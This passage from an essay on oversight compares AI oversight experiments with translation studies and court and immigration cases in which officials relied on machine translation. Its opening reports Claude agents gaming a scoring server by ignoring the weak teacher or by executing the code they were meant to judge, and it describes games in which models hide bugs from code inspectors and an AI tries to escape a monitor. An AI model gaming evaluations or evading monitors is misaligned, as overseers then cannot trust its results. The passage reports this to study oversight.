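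Students did much worse on ChatGPT reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of several replies people will prefer, and recovered only about 10% of the gap. This task is the closest to how developers train chat models on human approval, and Burns and colleagues conclude that such training may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Anthropic's more recent *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working as independent researchers on the same problem with two small open models. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in seven days by tuning existing methods. The agents reached 97% after five more days and 800 combined hours of work. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, two tasks they had not used to develop it. But it brought no statistically significant improvement on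 Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

The agents could send each idea to a server that returned its score. Because the score depends on the right answers, the agents indirectly had the expert help that Cotra's setup withholds. Yudkowsky's warning against trying too many times applies here, because 800 hours of trial and error against an answer key will also find tricks that work only for that key. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. Another found that it could run the code it was supposed to judge and see the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, and says that such agents tend to exploit features peculiar to the models and data they are given. The scores on the unfamiliar tasks are therefore better evidence than the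 97%.

Engels and colleagues asked how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. In one, a model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the code. In another, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it. The other two were debate and the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to find a secret killer.

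They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, under which an overseer with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. Each model had a general rating, taken from a public site where people compare chatbots, and a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance that a trusted model could oversee a system 400 points above it in general ability, allowing for a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the probabilities multiply. The overall chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the faulty code game and 9.4% for the escape game.

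Debate was the most promising of the four, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters did not become harder to judge. But 51.7% is not obviously a success, since a judge who picked one of two sides at random would be right half the time. The figures also come from early-2025 models and simplified games. Among the models that hid faults in code, for instance, the stronger ones were no better at hiding them, only more likely to write a fault that worked. Still, the study offers a way to estimate how quickly a method gets worse as the gap grows, which is not possible in translation experiments with a fixed system and one group of readers.

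### Correcting a translation without reading the original

Translation researchers were running experiments like these long before Cotra proposed them. By 2004 some had begun to study monolingual post-editing, in which people who cannot read the original correct the machine's output. Bilinguals then score the result, as the experts would in Cotra's proposal.

Koehn (2010), in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, asked ten people who knew neither Arabic nor Chinese to produce English versions of news stories in those languages. They could correct the machine's translation, and an interface could also show them translation options. The statistical systems of the time built sentences from short phrases and stored several possible translations of each phrase, with a probability for each. A reader shown both "bank" and "shore" could pick whichever suited the story.

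On average, the ten monolingual translators got 35% of the Arabic sentences and 28% of the Chinese sentences right. Translations by bilinguals scored only 61% and 66% by the same standard, so the monolingual translators reached about 57% of the expert score for Arabic and 42% for Chinese. As of 2015, little research had examined whether such readers do better with translation options or with a finished translation to correct.

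Options reveal alternatives that a single fluent answer hides, as does the exam participants' habit of asking about each answer separately. Neither helps when the right alternative is missing from the system's list.

Koehn also found that knowledge of the subject mattered. To take an invented example, a football fan who reads that "the guard of the door stopped the punishment" will write that the goalkeeper saved the penalty, while someone who doesn't follow football may only tidy the grammar.

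In *Monolingual post-editing by a domain expert is highly effective for translation triage* (2014), Schwartz had a monolingual expert in the subject of a French scientific article correct a machine translation of it into English. The idea came from earlier work with monolingual post-editors, which he and others reported in *Machine Translation and Monolingual Postediting* (2014). He concluded that the expert could successfully sort the sentences and send only the hardest ones to a bilingual, which substantially reduced the bilingual's workload. The study involved one expert and one article, so it shows that the arrangement can work but not how often it does.

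Knowing the subject can make up for not being able to read the original only to the extent that the original is predictable. An expert will correct a garbled description of a standard method because she knows what the method involves, but she can't predict the article's new finding. If the machine drops the "not" from "the treatment did not help", the mistranslation may seem more plausible to her than the truth would. An overseer who knows a field well has the same difficulty with an AI system's original research, because her expertise helps her least in judging whether a surprising claim is right.

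A different approach gives the monolingual reader a partner. *Translation by iterative collaboration between monolingual users* (Hu, Bederson and Resnik, 2010) presents a process in which people who speak only the language of the original work with people who speak only the language of the translation, sending messages back and forth through machine translation. The first group knows what the text should mean, and the second can tell whether the translation makes sense. In the terms of the first section, the process pairs an outbound user with an inbound one.

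It worked well on easy material. Hu, Bederson and colleagues (2011) used a later version, MonoTrans2, to translate children's books, and had two bilingual evaluators rate each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and adequacy. Both evaluators gave full marks to 68% of the sentences, compared with 10% for Google Translate's output. About a third of the sentences still fell short of full marks after people on both sides had worked on them. A modern system would start from a much higher score than 10%, so the same process would now have less room to help.

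*The Value of Monolingual Crowdsourcing in a Real-World Translation Scenario* (Hu, Resnik and colleagues, 2011) also simulated the process with emergency text messages in Haitian Creole, and a third version ran among ordinary web users. According to Hu's dissertation, *Crowdsourced Monolingual Translation*, the systems improved translation quality across these settings. But a 2010 paper on a related method excluded medical reports, business contracts and literature, describing a qualified bilingual translator as absolutely necessary for them.

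The pair of monolingual speakers has no close equivalent in the AI experiments, because it relies on a person who understands the original. If an AI system summarises a case file, its overseer might be able to work with the person who wrote the file, but there is no such person when a superhuman system produces a new idea.

### The two literatures side by side

The table below summarizes the main studies. The scores measure different things, from exam answers to perfect sentences, so they are not comparable across rows. "Remaining gap" is the distance to the expert standard, or to a perfect score where the experts or an answer key supplied the labels. The row for Ki and colleagues repeats the result for the question table, the aid that did best in their experiment on sharing translations.

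| Study | Overseer | Aid | Expert standard | Gain | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation** | | | | | |
| Koehn | People with no Arabic or Chinese | Machine output and translation options | Bilingual translators: 61% (Arabic), 66% (Chinese) | Reached 35% and 28% | 26 and 38 points |
| Hu and colleagues, children's books | Two groups who each read one language | Machine translation between them | Full marks from two bilinguals | 10% to 68% of sentences | 32 points |
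| Ki and colleagues | English speakers with little or no Spanish | Table of questions and answers | Labels from bilingual annotators | 65.9% to 76.5% | 23.5 points |
| **AI oversight** | | | | | |
| Bowman and colleagues, exams | People without specialist knowledge | Chat with an unreliable assistant | Specialists: 90% (estimate) | 57.2% to 75.4% | 14.6 points |
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | People with five minutes to read | Chat with an unreliable assistant | Readers with no time limit: 93.5% | 48.6% to 76.8% | 16.7 points |
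| Rahman and colleagues | People with strong opinions on COVID-19 | Debate between two models | Labels from expert fact-checking | 63.2% to 70.1% | 29.9 points |
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks | Model at the level of GPT-2 | Training that favours the strong model's confident answers | Strong model trained on correct answers | Nearly 80% of the gap recovered | About 20% of the gap |
| Anthropic, coding | Small open model | Best method found by Claude agents | Strong model trained on correct answers | 47% of the gap recovered | 53% of the gap |

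## Cases in which police, immigration officers and courts relied on wrong translations

In the experiments with readers and overseers, a bilingual person or an answer key eventually showed which decisions were wrong. Officers and judges who act on translations at work get no such feedback, and someone who reads both languages needs a reason to check a particular text. In the cases below, the reason was usually something an official had already done based on the translation, such as arresting a man or refusing an asylum claim.

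### A morning greeting

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself smiling next to a bulldozer, with a coffee and a cigarette. He was at a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. The caption appears to have been a single Arabic word, a colloquial way to say good morning. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

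Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man on suspicion of incitement after Facebook automatically translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". Magid (2017) reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* that they realised their mistake only while questioning him. They released him after several hours, and he later deleted the post. A Facebook engineering manager apologised to him and his family in a statement to Gizmodo, printed in *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*.

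A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest, the suspicion and the release to Magid. The newspaper Haaretz, which broke the story, reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's account to the news agency AFP, according to The Express Tribune's *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

Facebook did not explain the error in its apology. Readers who knew Arabic discussed possible causes in the comments on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. Several pointed out that changing one letter of the caption gives a word meaning "slaughter them". Another found a dictionary sense of the verb, "to attack by morning", that he had never heard anyone use. A third explanation was confusion with a similar word that can mean "hurt". Whatever the cause,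 the software produced a short, grammatical threat, and nothing in its wording would have shown an officer that it was wrong.

Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the officers took the photograph as support for the translation. Like the tenant in Kraków, the police judged the message by its context, but here the context made the wrong translation seem plausible because it fit what they already feared. A second translation system might have helped them more, as it helped the intelligence analysts reading Persian. One of the blog's readers put the word into Google Translate and got "Become them".

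### A trooper's question in Kansas

Three weeks before that arrest, a police officer in the United States had the opposite problem, because he knew what he wanted to say but could not read the software's translation.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Police may search a car without a warrant if the driver agrees, but prosecutors then have to prove that the consent was clear, informed and free. If they cannot, a judge may suppress the evidence, which means the prosecution cannot use it.

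On 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper, Ryan Wolting, stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora because his car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on the laptop in his patrol car, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. Eventually Wolting typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car.

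Nobody recorded what appeared on the screen. When someone later entered the first version of the question, Google Translate produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* usually means to look for something, and Google Translate turned the sentence back into English as "Can I find the car". Cruz-Zamora had answered, "Ah okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." Wolting then searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

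Two professional interpreters explained the translation problem at a hearing in May 2018. One had transcribed and translated the audio from the patrol car's camera. The other had reviewed the recording and counted nine times when the driver said he did not understand. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas suppressed the drugs as evidence.

The software translated only Trooper Wolting's questions. Cruz-Zamora replied in Spanish or broken English, and Wolting heard the Spanish answers untranslated. He testified that he could not verify the output but felt that the answers were "appropriate" to his questions. The parent and the nanny in the Igbo chat had also relied on whether the replies seemed to fit.

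How strongly an appropriate answer suggests that the question was translated correctly depends on the question. If Wolting asked where the driver was going and heard "Kansas City", the driver had almost certainly understood him, because few mistranslations of the question would produce that answer. "Yes, go" could follow nearly any question, and a nervous man might also say it in response to an order. Judge Carlos Murguia made a similar distinction. He thought that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to learn a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal. His stated reason was that the software translates word for word and ignores context.

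Wolting testified that Cruz-Zamora, who had $7,700 in cash in the car, told him not to steal his money. This suggests that Cruz-Zamora probably did understand that Wolting was about to search the car. But he may not have known that he could refuse, and he testified that he did not know this. Murguia did not discuss the remark in his analysis. He held that it was impossible to know whether Cruz-Zamora was consenting or obeying what he took to be a command.

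Wolting could have found the flaw in a few seconds with a backtranslation, because the result, "Can I find the car", should have made him try another wording. The experiments suggest that backtranslation would also have made some correct translations look wrong to him.

### A driver's answers in Pennsylvania

On 12 December 2018, state trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Carmenates on Interstate 80 in Pennsylvania for driving too close to a lorry. Hoy spoke no Spanish and Carmenates only a few words of English. They handed Hoy's phone back and forth, each speaking into Google Translate. If either paused mid-sentence, the app stopped recording and began to translate.

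On the patrol car video, the driver speaks at length, but the app gave no translation for many of his replies and shortened others to nonsense. One translation included "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". There was a large toy bear on top of the luggage in the back of the car. Hoy still testified that he had had no trouble understanding the answers.

About 12 minutes into the stop, Hoy asked through the app whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates said "sí", walked to his car and took out a suitcase. Hoy then stopped using the app and pointed at a duffel bag. Carmenates opened the bag, which contained marijuana, and Hoy found about 39 pounds in the bags. Carmenates testified that he thought Hoy only wanted to see the luggage, and that he did not think he could say no once Hoy began pointing.

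The app failed to translate the driver's answers. Trooper Hoy's request would have been vague even in a perfect translation, because he used the word "see" instead of "search" or "look inside". He also had a consent form in his car that the state police had translated into Spanish, but he did not use it.

The trial judge saw the problem on the video. Hoy conceded under cross-examination that Google Translate was "not 100 percent accurate at times". The judge suppressed the drug evidence in June 2019, six months after the stop. The prosecution appealed, and the case went on for another two and a half years.

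### Courts that accepted the translation

On the first appeal, three judges of the Pennsylvania Superior Court reversed the decision. McLaughlin (2020), in *Com. v. Carmenates*, wrote that the app had enabled the two men to understand each other "sufficiently". The judges considered it most important that Carmenates opened the bag without complaint when the trooper pointed at it, which they took to show that he understood what the trooper wanted. They gave no weight to his feeling that he had to obey, because the legal test is how a reasonable person would have seen the situation.

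The court then agreed to rehear the appeal before nine judges and withdrew the first ruling. The new opinion, by Dubow (2021) in *Com. v. Carmenates*, restored the trial judge's decision three years and two days after the stop. Both opinions accept that there was a language barrier, but they differ on how much a person has to understand before his agreement counts, a question no translator could settle. They also describe the stop differently. McLaughlin reasoned that the trooper had returned the driver's papers before asking about the luggage, which would have made it easier to refuse. Dubow found that the trooper still had them, and McLaughlin's own summary of the facts matches her finding.

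In 2017, a federal court in Texas accepted app-translated consent in *United States v. Salas Antuna*. The trooper first asked in English whether he could look and search, pointing to his eyes and then to the boot of the car. The driver opened it, and the trooper found nothing. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the trooper then used Google Translate to work out how to ask in Spanish. He asked "¿Puedo buscar?" twice, the driver said yes both times, and this time the trooper found methamphetamine. The judge acknowledged that the Spanish was not legally precise but allowed the evidence. Murguia thought the Kansas stop was different because the Texas driver had already shown, by opening the boot, that he understood the request in English, so his consent did not depend on the app alone.

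The Kansas prosecutors also relied on the Texas decision to argue for the good-faith exception, a narrow rule that allows evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake. They argued that the mistake was Google's, and that a person who speaks no Spanish could never tell whether a translation from Google or a live interpreter was accurate.

That is true of a single sentence, and it describes the monolingual user's position well. But accepting it as an excuse would protect officials most when they were least able to check their tools. A live interpreter would have heard the driver say that he did not understand, and could have rephrased the question. Murguia rejected the argument, noting that the federal appeals court for the region had not applied the exception to an officer's own factual mistakes. He treated the decision to rely on Google Translate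 as Wolting's own. Wolting had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable, but testified that he had not known one was available.

On 1 October 2021, a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled on a similar stop, in which the app had apparently used the verb *registrar* for "search". The judge was not convinced that this was accurate, because the government had offered no evidence that *registrar* means "to search". He contrasted the case with two others in which courts had found *buscar* good enough, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent*.

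In fact *registrar* is the ordinary Spanish verb for searching a car or a suitcase, and it fits the request better than *buscar*. The judge had some reason to be suspicious, because the recording of the stop contained other translation errors. But like the trooper, he could not assess the Spanish himself, and nobody had called a witness who could. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports that, despite his doubts about the translation, he did not suppress the fentanyl that the officer had found.

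### Vetting refugees' posts

The officials in the traffic stops each chose to use the software, but in 2019 ProPublica reported that U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on applications to enter or stay in the country, had told its officers to use it. An internal USCIS manual for officers who examine refugees' social media described free online services such as Google's as the most efficient way to translate foreign-language posts, and gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. The International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid organisation, obtained the manual through a public records request.

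The manual covered people whose spouse or parent already had refugee status in the United States. The country admitted 1,679 of them in 2017, about 3% of its refugee admissions that year. ProPublica could not establish whether officers followed the same procedure for other applicants. USCIS had said it would not refuse a refugee solely because of information from social media.

ProPublica did not have any of the posts officers had examined, so it asked language teachers to test the software on recent tweets. In one, an Urdu speaker wrote that he had been spanked a lot and had also received a lot of love from his parents. Google translated this as "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." An officer would notice the error but might still remember the word "beating". A satirical Persian tweet asked, "Whose child lives in America?", a jibe at Iranian officials with relatives in the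 West. Google translated it as "When will you taste America?" and Microsoft's service as "Who is the American?" Both are grammatical questions, and an anxious reader could take Google's for a threat.

USCIS already had evidence of the problem from its own pilot programmes. A draft review of one had concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient", and another had needed native Arabic speakers to assess two cases fully. In the manual, USCIS conceded that the free services might occasionally be inadequate for dialect or colloquial language, and left each officer to decide when to ask for an expert translator. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that an officer who does not know the language is unlikely to recognise when a post needs an expert translator. The museum experiment gives her objection some support.

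ProPublica did not identify any refugee whom officers had refused because of a mistranslation, so nobody can say who discovered such an error, how long it took or what harm it did. There may have been no such refusals, or few people may have been in a position to discover them. Refused refugees can ask for a review, but their advocates told ProPublica that refugees typically learn little about why they were refused. A mistranslation that made a real threat look harmless would be even harder to notice, because the officer would move on to the next post.

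### One pronoun in an asylum claim

*AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (Rest of World, 2023) describes an Afghan woman who had fled to the United States. She told officials in her first interviews that she had gone through a particular event alone, but the machine translation of her written application had "we" where she had written "I". A US judge saw the discrepancy and rejected her asylum claim. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, a network that helps migrants, later compared the documents and found the changed pronouns.

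The software mistranslated the applicant's words into English, so she was an outbound user and the judge an inbound one. The judge sensibly tested her story by comparing her written statement with an earlier interview, and he was right that the two did not match. But he attributed the mismatch to the applicant when the software had caused it, a mistake that readers in the chat experiment also made.

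The error lasted until after the refusal, but exactly how long is unclear. Rest of World dates Mirkhail's discovery to 2020 and describes the woman as a Pashto speaker. On PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator described what is almost certainly the same case, but presented it as recent and involving Dari, Afghanistan's other main language. Both accounts come from people who work with Respond Crisis Translation, and neither outlet published the documents. The details are believable, but they have not faced the kind of cross-examination that the traffic stops did.

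In *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*, Respond Crisis Translation mentions an asylum seeker who described abuse by "mi jefe". The phrase literally means "my boss", but many Spanish speakers use it for their father. An official who read the literal translation could mistake domestic violence for abuse at work.

Muhammed Yaseen, a member of the organisation's Afghan team, told Rest of World that if people relied on machines, he would expect at least 40% of decisions on refugees' asylum applications to be wrong. This was a prediction, and no one appears to have counted actual errors. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation report carried by the Taipei Times (September 2023), the organisation's founder cited 40% as a translator's estimate. The organisation's own documented total is much smaller. *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* attributes the rejection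 of "at least one" Afghan refugee's claim in the preceding year to machine translation.

By 2025 Respond Crisis Translation was describing the problem as widespread. Its *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports that applicants who can't afford translators use machine translation for the hundreds of documents in their files, and that officials often refuse them over the resulting inconsistencies. It does not give the number of refusals. The group provides human translation and campaigns for governments to pay for it, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it also sees refused files that few others see.

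### 350,000 lines in New Zealand

In October 2026, *Police AI* (Pennington, 2026) described the most recent case, drawing on hundreds of pages of internal emails and reports that the New Zealand police had released to the broadcaster RNZ. In one investigation, probably a financial one in 2025, officers extracted conversations on the Chinese messaging service WeChat from mobile phones. An investigator put 350,000 lines of the Chinese material into Google Translate, which the police had not approved as secure. Investigators explained in an email that they had to grade the data to decide what to pass to the translators, and that the case might otherwise run for years. No mistranslation is known in this case.

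The documents describe this as a security breach. The investigator had sent confidential evidence to an outside company's servers, which would have been a breach even if the translation had been perfect. Pennington reports no sign that the translation contained errors or that anyone checked it.

The investigator's approach had worked before. In 2024, detectives on a murder case had 250 hours of intercepted calls in Mandarin and too few interpreters. They ran the recordings through Whisper, the speech system used in the French listening game. Whisper took ten hours, while a person would have taken about 750 hours and cost about $50,000. The detectives used the output to decide which conversations to concentrate on, and qualified human translators later had to validate all the evidence.

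This arrangement protects the court from a wrong translation of anything that becomes evidence. But no translator hears the conversations that the software made look unimportant. If Whisper turned an admission into small talk, or lost a remark that would have cleared a suspect, the recording would be set aside unchecked.

The police had tried to limit the risk with rules, including a ban on using Whisper to transcribe English. A six-month test showed that officers had broken this rule many times, and one team had used AI to produce a document for disclosure in legal proceedings. The head of the unit that ran the test called the breaches "unfortunate but not unexpected", given the pressure on investigators. Police mostly withdrew Whisper in March 2025 and brought it back about half a year later, partly because officers without it were turning to unsecured services.

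### Who finds the errors

The table covers the four cases in which someone established that communication had failed.

| Case | What failed | Who found it | What made them look | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Bank | The man's caption, into Hebrew | Police, while questioning him | His arrest | Hours |
| Kansas | The trooper's question, into Spanish | Two interpreters | The defence's attempt to suppress the drugs | Eight and a half months to the ruling |
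| Pennsylvania | The driver's answers, into English, and a vague question | The trial judge, with the video | The defence's attempt to suppress the drugs | Six months to the first ruling, three years to the last |
| Afghan claim | The applicant's statement, into English | A translator helping her | The refusal | Unknown, but after the refusal |

None of these officials found the error by reading the output more carefully. In three of the four cases they had a visible warning. A driver kept asking what the trooper meant, one sentence mentioned a bear and a coat, and two accounts did not match. Each time, the officials carried on or blamed the other person, as people in the chat experiment had.

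In every case, the person whose words were translated knew what they had meant but could not see how the software had translated them. The construction worker, for example, knew what he had written, and the asylum seeker knew that she had been alone. The mistake came to light when someone compared the original with the translation, which took a bilingual person or, in the West Bank, a conversation with the construction worker.

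Finding these errors also took someone with a reason to look for them. A defendant facing drug charges has a lawyer whose job is to find faults in the prosecution's evidence, and a court that will hear from interpreters. This arrangement resembles debate between AI systems. A refused asylum seeker may have nobody to check the translation unless a group such as Respond Crisis Translation takes up her case.

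The same incentive can produce false alarms, because a defendant gains if a judge believes that he misunderstood, whether or not he did. Murguia discusses a 2005 Kansas case, which involved no translation software, in which a Mandarin speaker claimed that she had mistaken an officer's request to look in her car for an order. An expert testified that she could not follow simple questions in English. But the jail had recorded a phone call in which she said that she had given the police permission, and the judge accepted the search.

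Software seems to be a weaker checker than human linguists. In 2025, eight linguists from Respond Crisis Translation made 655 evaluations of chatbot answers to questions refugees might ask, in English and four other languages. A model from Google's Gemini family evaluated the same answers. The linguists found differences in tone and empathy between the languages in 241 cases, and the model found them in 159. The linguists often said they were unsure whether an answer was fair, while the model never did. The answers were advice, not translations, and tone is partly a matter of opinion, so the gap of 82 cases is not a count of missed mistranslations.

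### Why the cases cannot show how often errors happen

Errors that nobody catches go unreported, so the number of published cases does not show how common errors are. Suppose that officials make *N* decisions that rely on machine translation, that a share *e* of them rest on a harmful error, and that a share *d* of those errors become public. The number of published cases is then *N* × *e* × *d*. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 decisions, ten cases would be published if one decision in a thousand were wrong and one error in ten became public, or if one decision in ten were wrong and one error in a thousand became public. Harmful errors would be a hundred times as common in the second scenario.

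Whether a translation error comes to light also depends on its consequences. The traffic stops reached a court because the troopers found drugs. A driver who misunderstood the same question but had no drugs in the car would have had no evidence to suppress and little reason to hire an interpreter. American case law on translated consent therefore consists mostly of searches that found something.

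Errors in a person's favour go unreported for a different reason. An applicant whose mistranslated statement is more favourable than the original has no reason to complain, and the official does not know about the error. Fluent errors are probably underreported too, because readers seldom notice them without the original. Of the four failures in the table, only the West Bank caption and the Afghan pronoun were wrong translations that read smoothly, and both came to light because they seriously harmed someone.

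Press interest also affects which cases become known. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, holds 26 news reports of the West Bank arrest, among them The Daily Dot's *Facebook Apologizes After Translation Fail Leads to False Arrest* (2017). It holds only one of the Afghan claim, although the man was held for several hours and the Afghan woman lost her claim to asylum. A mistranslated "good morning" is a more striking story than a mistranslated pronoun. The arrest was also easier to report, because police confirmed it within days, while asylum files are private.

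The documented failures are also several years old. The arrest and the traffic stops date from 2017 to 2020, and translation software has improved since. The small number of well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 does not show that the problem has gone away. Better software lowers *e*, but it may also lower *d* if the remaining errors read more smoothly.

To measure *e*, someone has to check translations that nobody has complained about. The New Zealand police could do this with material they already hold. If a Mandarin speaker checked 1,000 lines chosen at random from the 350,000, including lines investigators had set aside, and found 30 seriously wrong, the error rate would be about 3%, give or take one percentage point. She could then see how many of the 30 errors had changed what the investigators passed on to the translators.

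## Data on whether people able to check translations are becoming fewer

The New Zealand police could measure the errors in their WeChat translations only if a Mandarin speaker compared a sample with the Chinese. Whether there will be enough such checkers depends on how many people study languages, how many work as translators and interpreters, and how good those people remain at spotting mistakes. Reports of decline often combine these quantities, though each can change without the others. If a university closes its German department, the number of working German translators may not change for years. A translator who becomes a nurse can still read German, and one who keeps her job may get worse at spotting mistakes.

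### People studying languages

In the United States, the latest census in the Modern Language Association's *Enrollments in Languages Other Than English* covers 2,455 colleges and universities in autumn 2021. The association has run the count since 1958. According to Inside Higher Ed, enrolments fell by 16.6%, or about 236,000, between autumn 2016 and autumn 2021, returning to roughly their 1998 level.

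This was the largest fall in the history of the census, but it also covered a longer interval than usual, partly because of the pandemic. *Enrollments in Languages Other than English* (Looney and Lusin, 2019) reported a fall of 9.2% from 2013 to 2016, or about 3.2% a year, compared with 3.6% a year from 2016 to 2021. The decline sped up only slightly, although the later period included the pandemic and a great improvement in machine translation.

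Language enrolments peaked in 2009 and have fallen since, according to Language Magazine. Free machine translation already existed, but the neural systems that made it read smoothly reached the public only around 2016. Better software may have put some students off later, but it cannot easily explain why the decline began.

Other factors could explain some of the fall in language enrolments. The total number of American students fell by 8% between 2016 and 2021, so language enrolments per student fell by only about 9%, though this figure is rough because the two counts are not directly comparable. Times Higher Education's *US sees record drop in enrolment on languages courses* (2023) names funding and a focus on job training as causes. Colleges also offered 651 fewer language programmes in 2016 than in 2013, so some students may have had no course to take.

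Axios' *College students bid adieu to foreign language classes* (2023) reports that enrolment fell 33.6% in German, 27.4% in Arabic and 26% in Modern Hebrew, but rose 38.3% in Korean. Translation apps handle Korean too, so their availability can't be the main factor in who enrols.

There is less evidence for other countries. The Association of Translation Companies' *Universities hold the key to reversing the UK's language crisis* announces a joint report in which three British professional bodies call for universities to protect their language courses. These bodies represent people who work with languages or employ those who do, and their call for investment is not a count of students. Newser's *We may have to rethink foreign language classes* mentions similar declines in other countries and suggests they have several causes.

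Enrolment is also a poor measure of the number of checkers, because most people who take a language course never become able to check a translation. In the museum experiment, harmful errors misled visitors who knew some Spanish as well as those who knew none. A fall in beginner enrolment therefore directly removes few checkers, while a much smaller fall among advanced students could matter more.

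Many bilingual people learned a language at home or before they migrated, so course enrolment figures don't include them. The Modern Language Association's *Enrollments in Languages Other Than English* (2015) describes an online map that shows enrolments alongside where speakers of 29 languages live. The speaker figures come from a separate source, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. A country could lose a quarter of its Arabic students and still gain Arabic speakers through migration. But it would not necessarily gain people able to check translations, since someone who speaks a language with her grandparents may not read it well or know its legal vocabulary. Vieira gave a similar warning about the colleagues who help British public servants with translation.

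### People employed as translators

The strongest evidence about jobs comes from *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025), which examines what happened to American translators after Google released its translation app in 2010. In the underlying paper, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more.

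A comparison like this can mislead. A region with many new immigrants might have both heavy use of Google Translate and a growing need for interpreters, which would hide any harm. In another region, translation agencies might close for unrelated reasons, and their customers might then turn to free software. The two economists therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people in a region use Google Translate but has no other effect on translators' jobs. If employment also falls where this variable raises usage, the software is more likely to be the cause. The second method supported the first result, though nobody can fully verify that the variable has no other effect on jobs.

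Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports a 0.71% drop in translator job growth for a slight rise in Google Translate use, and about 28,000 fewer jobs in total. These are probably jobs that would otherwise have existed, not dismissals. According to the Financial Times' 2026 column *How AI has de-skilled translation*, growth in the number of translators and interpreters almost stopped around 2010, and their pay relative to the average worker's peaked at about the same time. The column adds that newer AI products seem to have had a greater effect and that the number of translators has now fallen.

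The timing alone would prove little, because 2010 also followed a deep recession. The comparison between regions is better evidence, since a national slump affects regions with heavy and light use of Google Translate roughly equally. But the comparison covers one country, and mostly a period before people could translate with chatbots.

Frey and Llanos-Paredes also found that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign language skills outside the translation profession. This may matter as much for checking translations as the loss of translators does. The Finnish public servants who could check their translations mostly relied on their own knowledge of the language. If employers stop favouring bilingual applicants for jobs in hospitals and police stations, fewer mistranslations will be seen by a colleague who could notice them.

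Job adverts give a more optimistic picture. The OECD's *Not lost in translation* used online vacancies to track demand for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, concluded in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* that translators were using AI to get more done and were not being replaced by it. Lightcast sells such data, and vacancies measure how many people employers want to hire, not how many translators are working. They also miss unadvertised freelance work. Still, the two findings are compatible, because employers could keep advertising for translators but for fewer than they would have without the software. The vacancies also all predate the release of ChatGPT.

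Averages may also obscure differences between parts of the market. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a threat to lower-value work and a continuing need for excellent translators at the expensive end. It mentions anecdotal reports of people leaving the industry and claims of a shortage of skilled subtitlers, but neither is a count. If the weakest translators leave first, the average skill of those who remain could rise while their number falls.

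Experience may not protect people from losing work, however. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) cites research in which freelancers in occupations exposed to generative AI lost contracts and earnings. Those with top ratings did no better than the rest, and may have done worse. The research covers freelancers generally, so it is only indirect evidence about translators.

Because the amount of machine translation keeps growing, the share that people could check falls even if the number of translators stays the same. A person checking 1,000 words an hour for 150 hours a month would get through 150,000 words, so checking the trillion words Google translates each month would take nearly seven million people working full time, though most of that text doesn't need checking.

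### Skill among those who remain

Many translators now spend their time on post-editing. Unlike monolingual post-editors, they can correct the machine's draft against the original, but they may write fewer translations of their own. Rajpal argues that their skills decline from disuse because time they once spent writing now goes to removing machine errors. Clients also pay less for correction than for translation from scratch, although finding an error in fluent text can take more care than writing a new translation.

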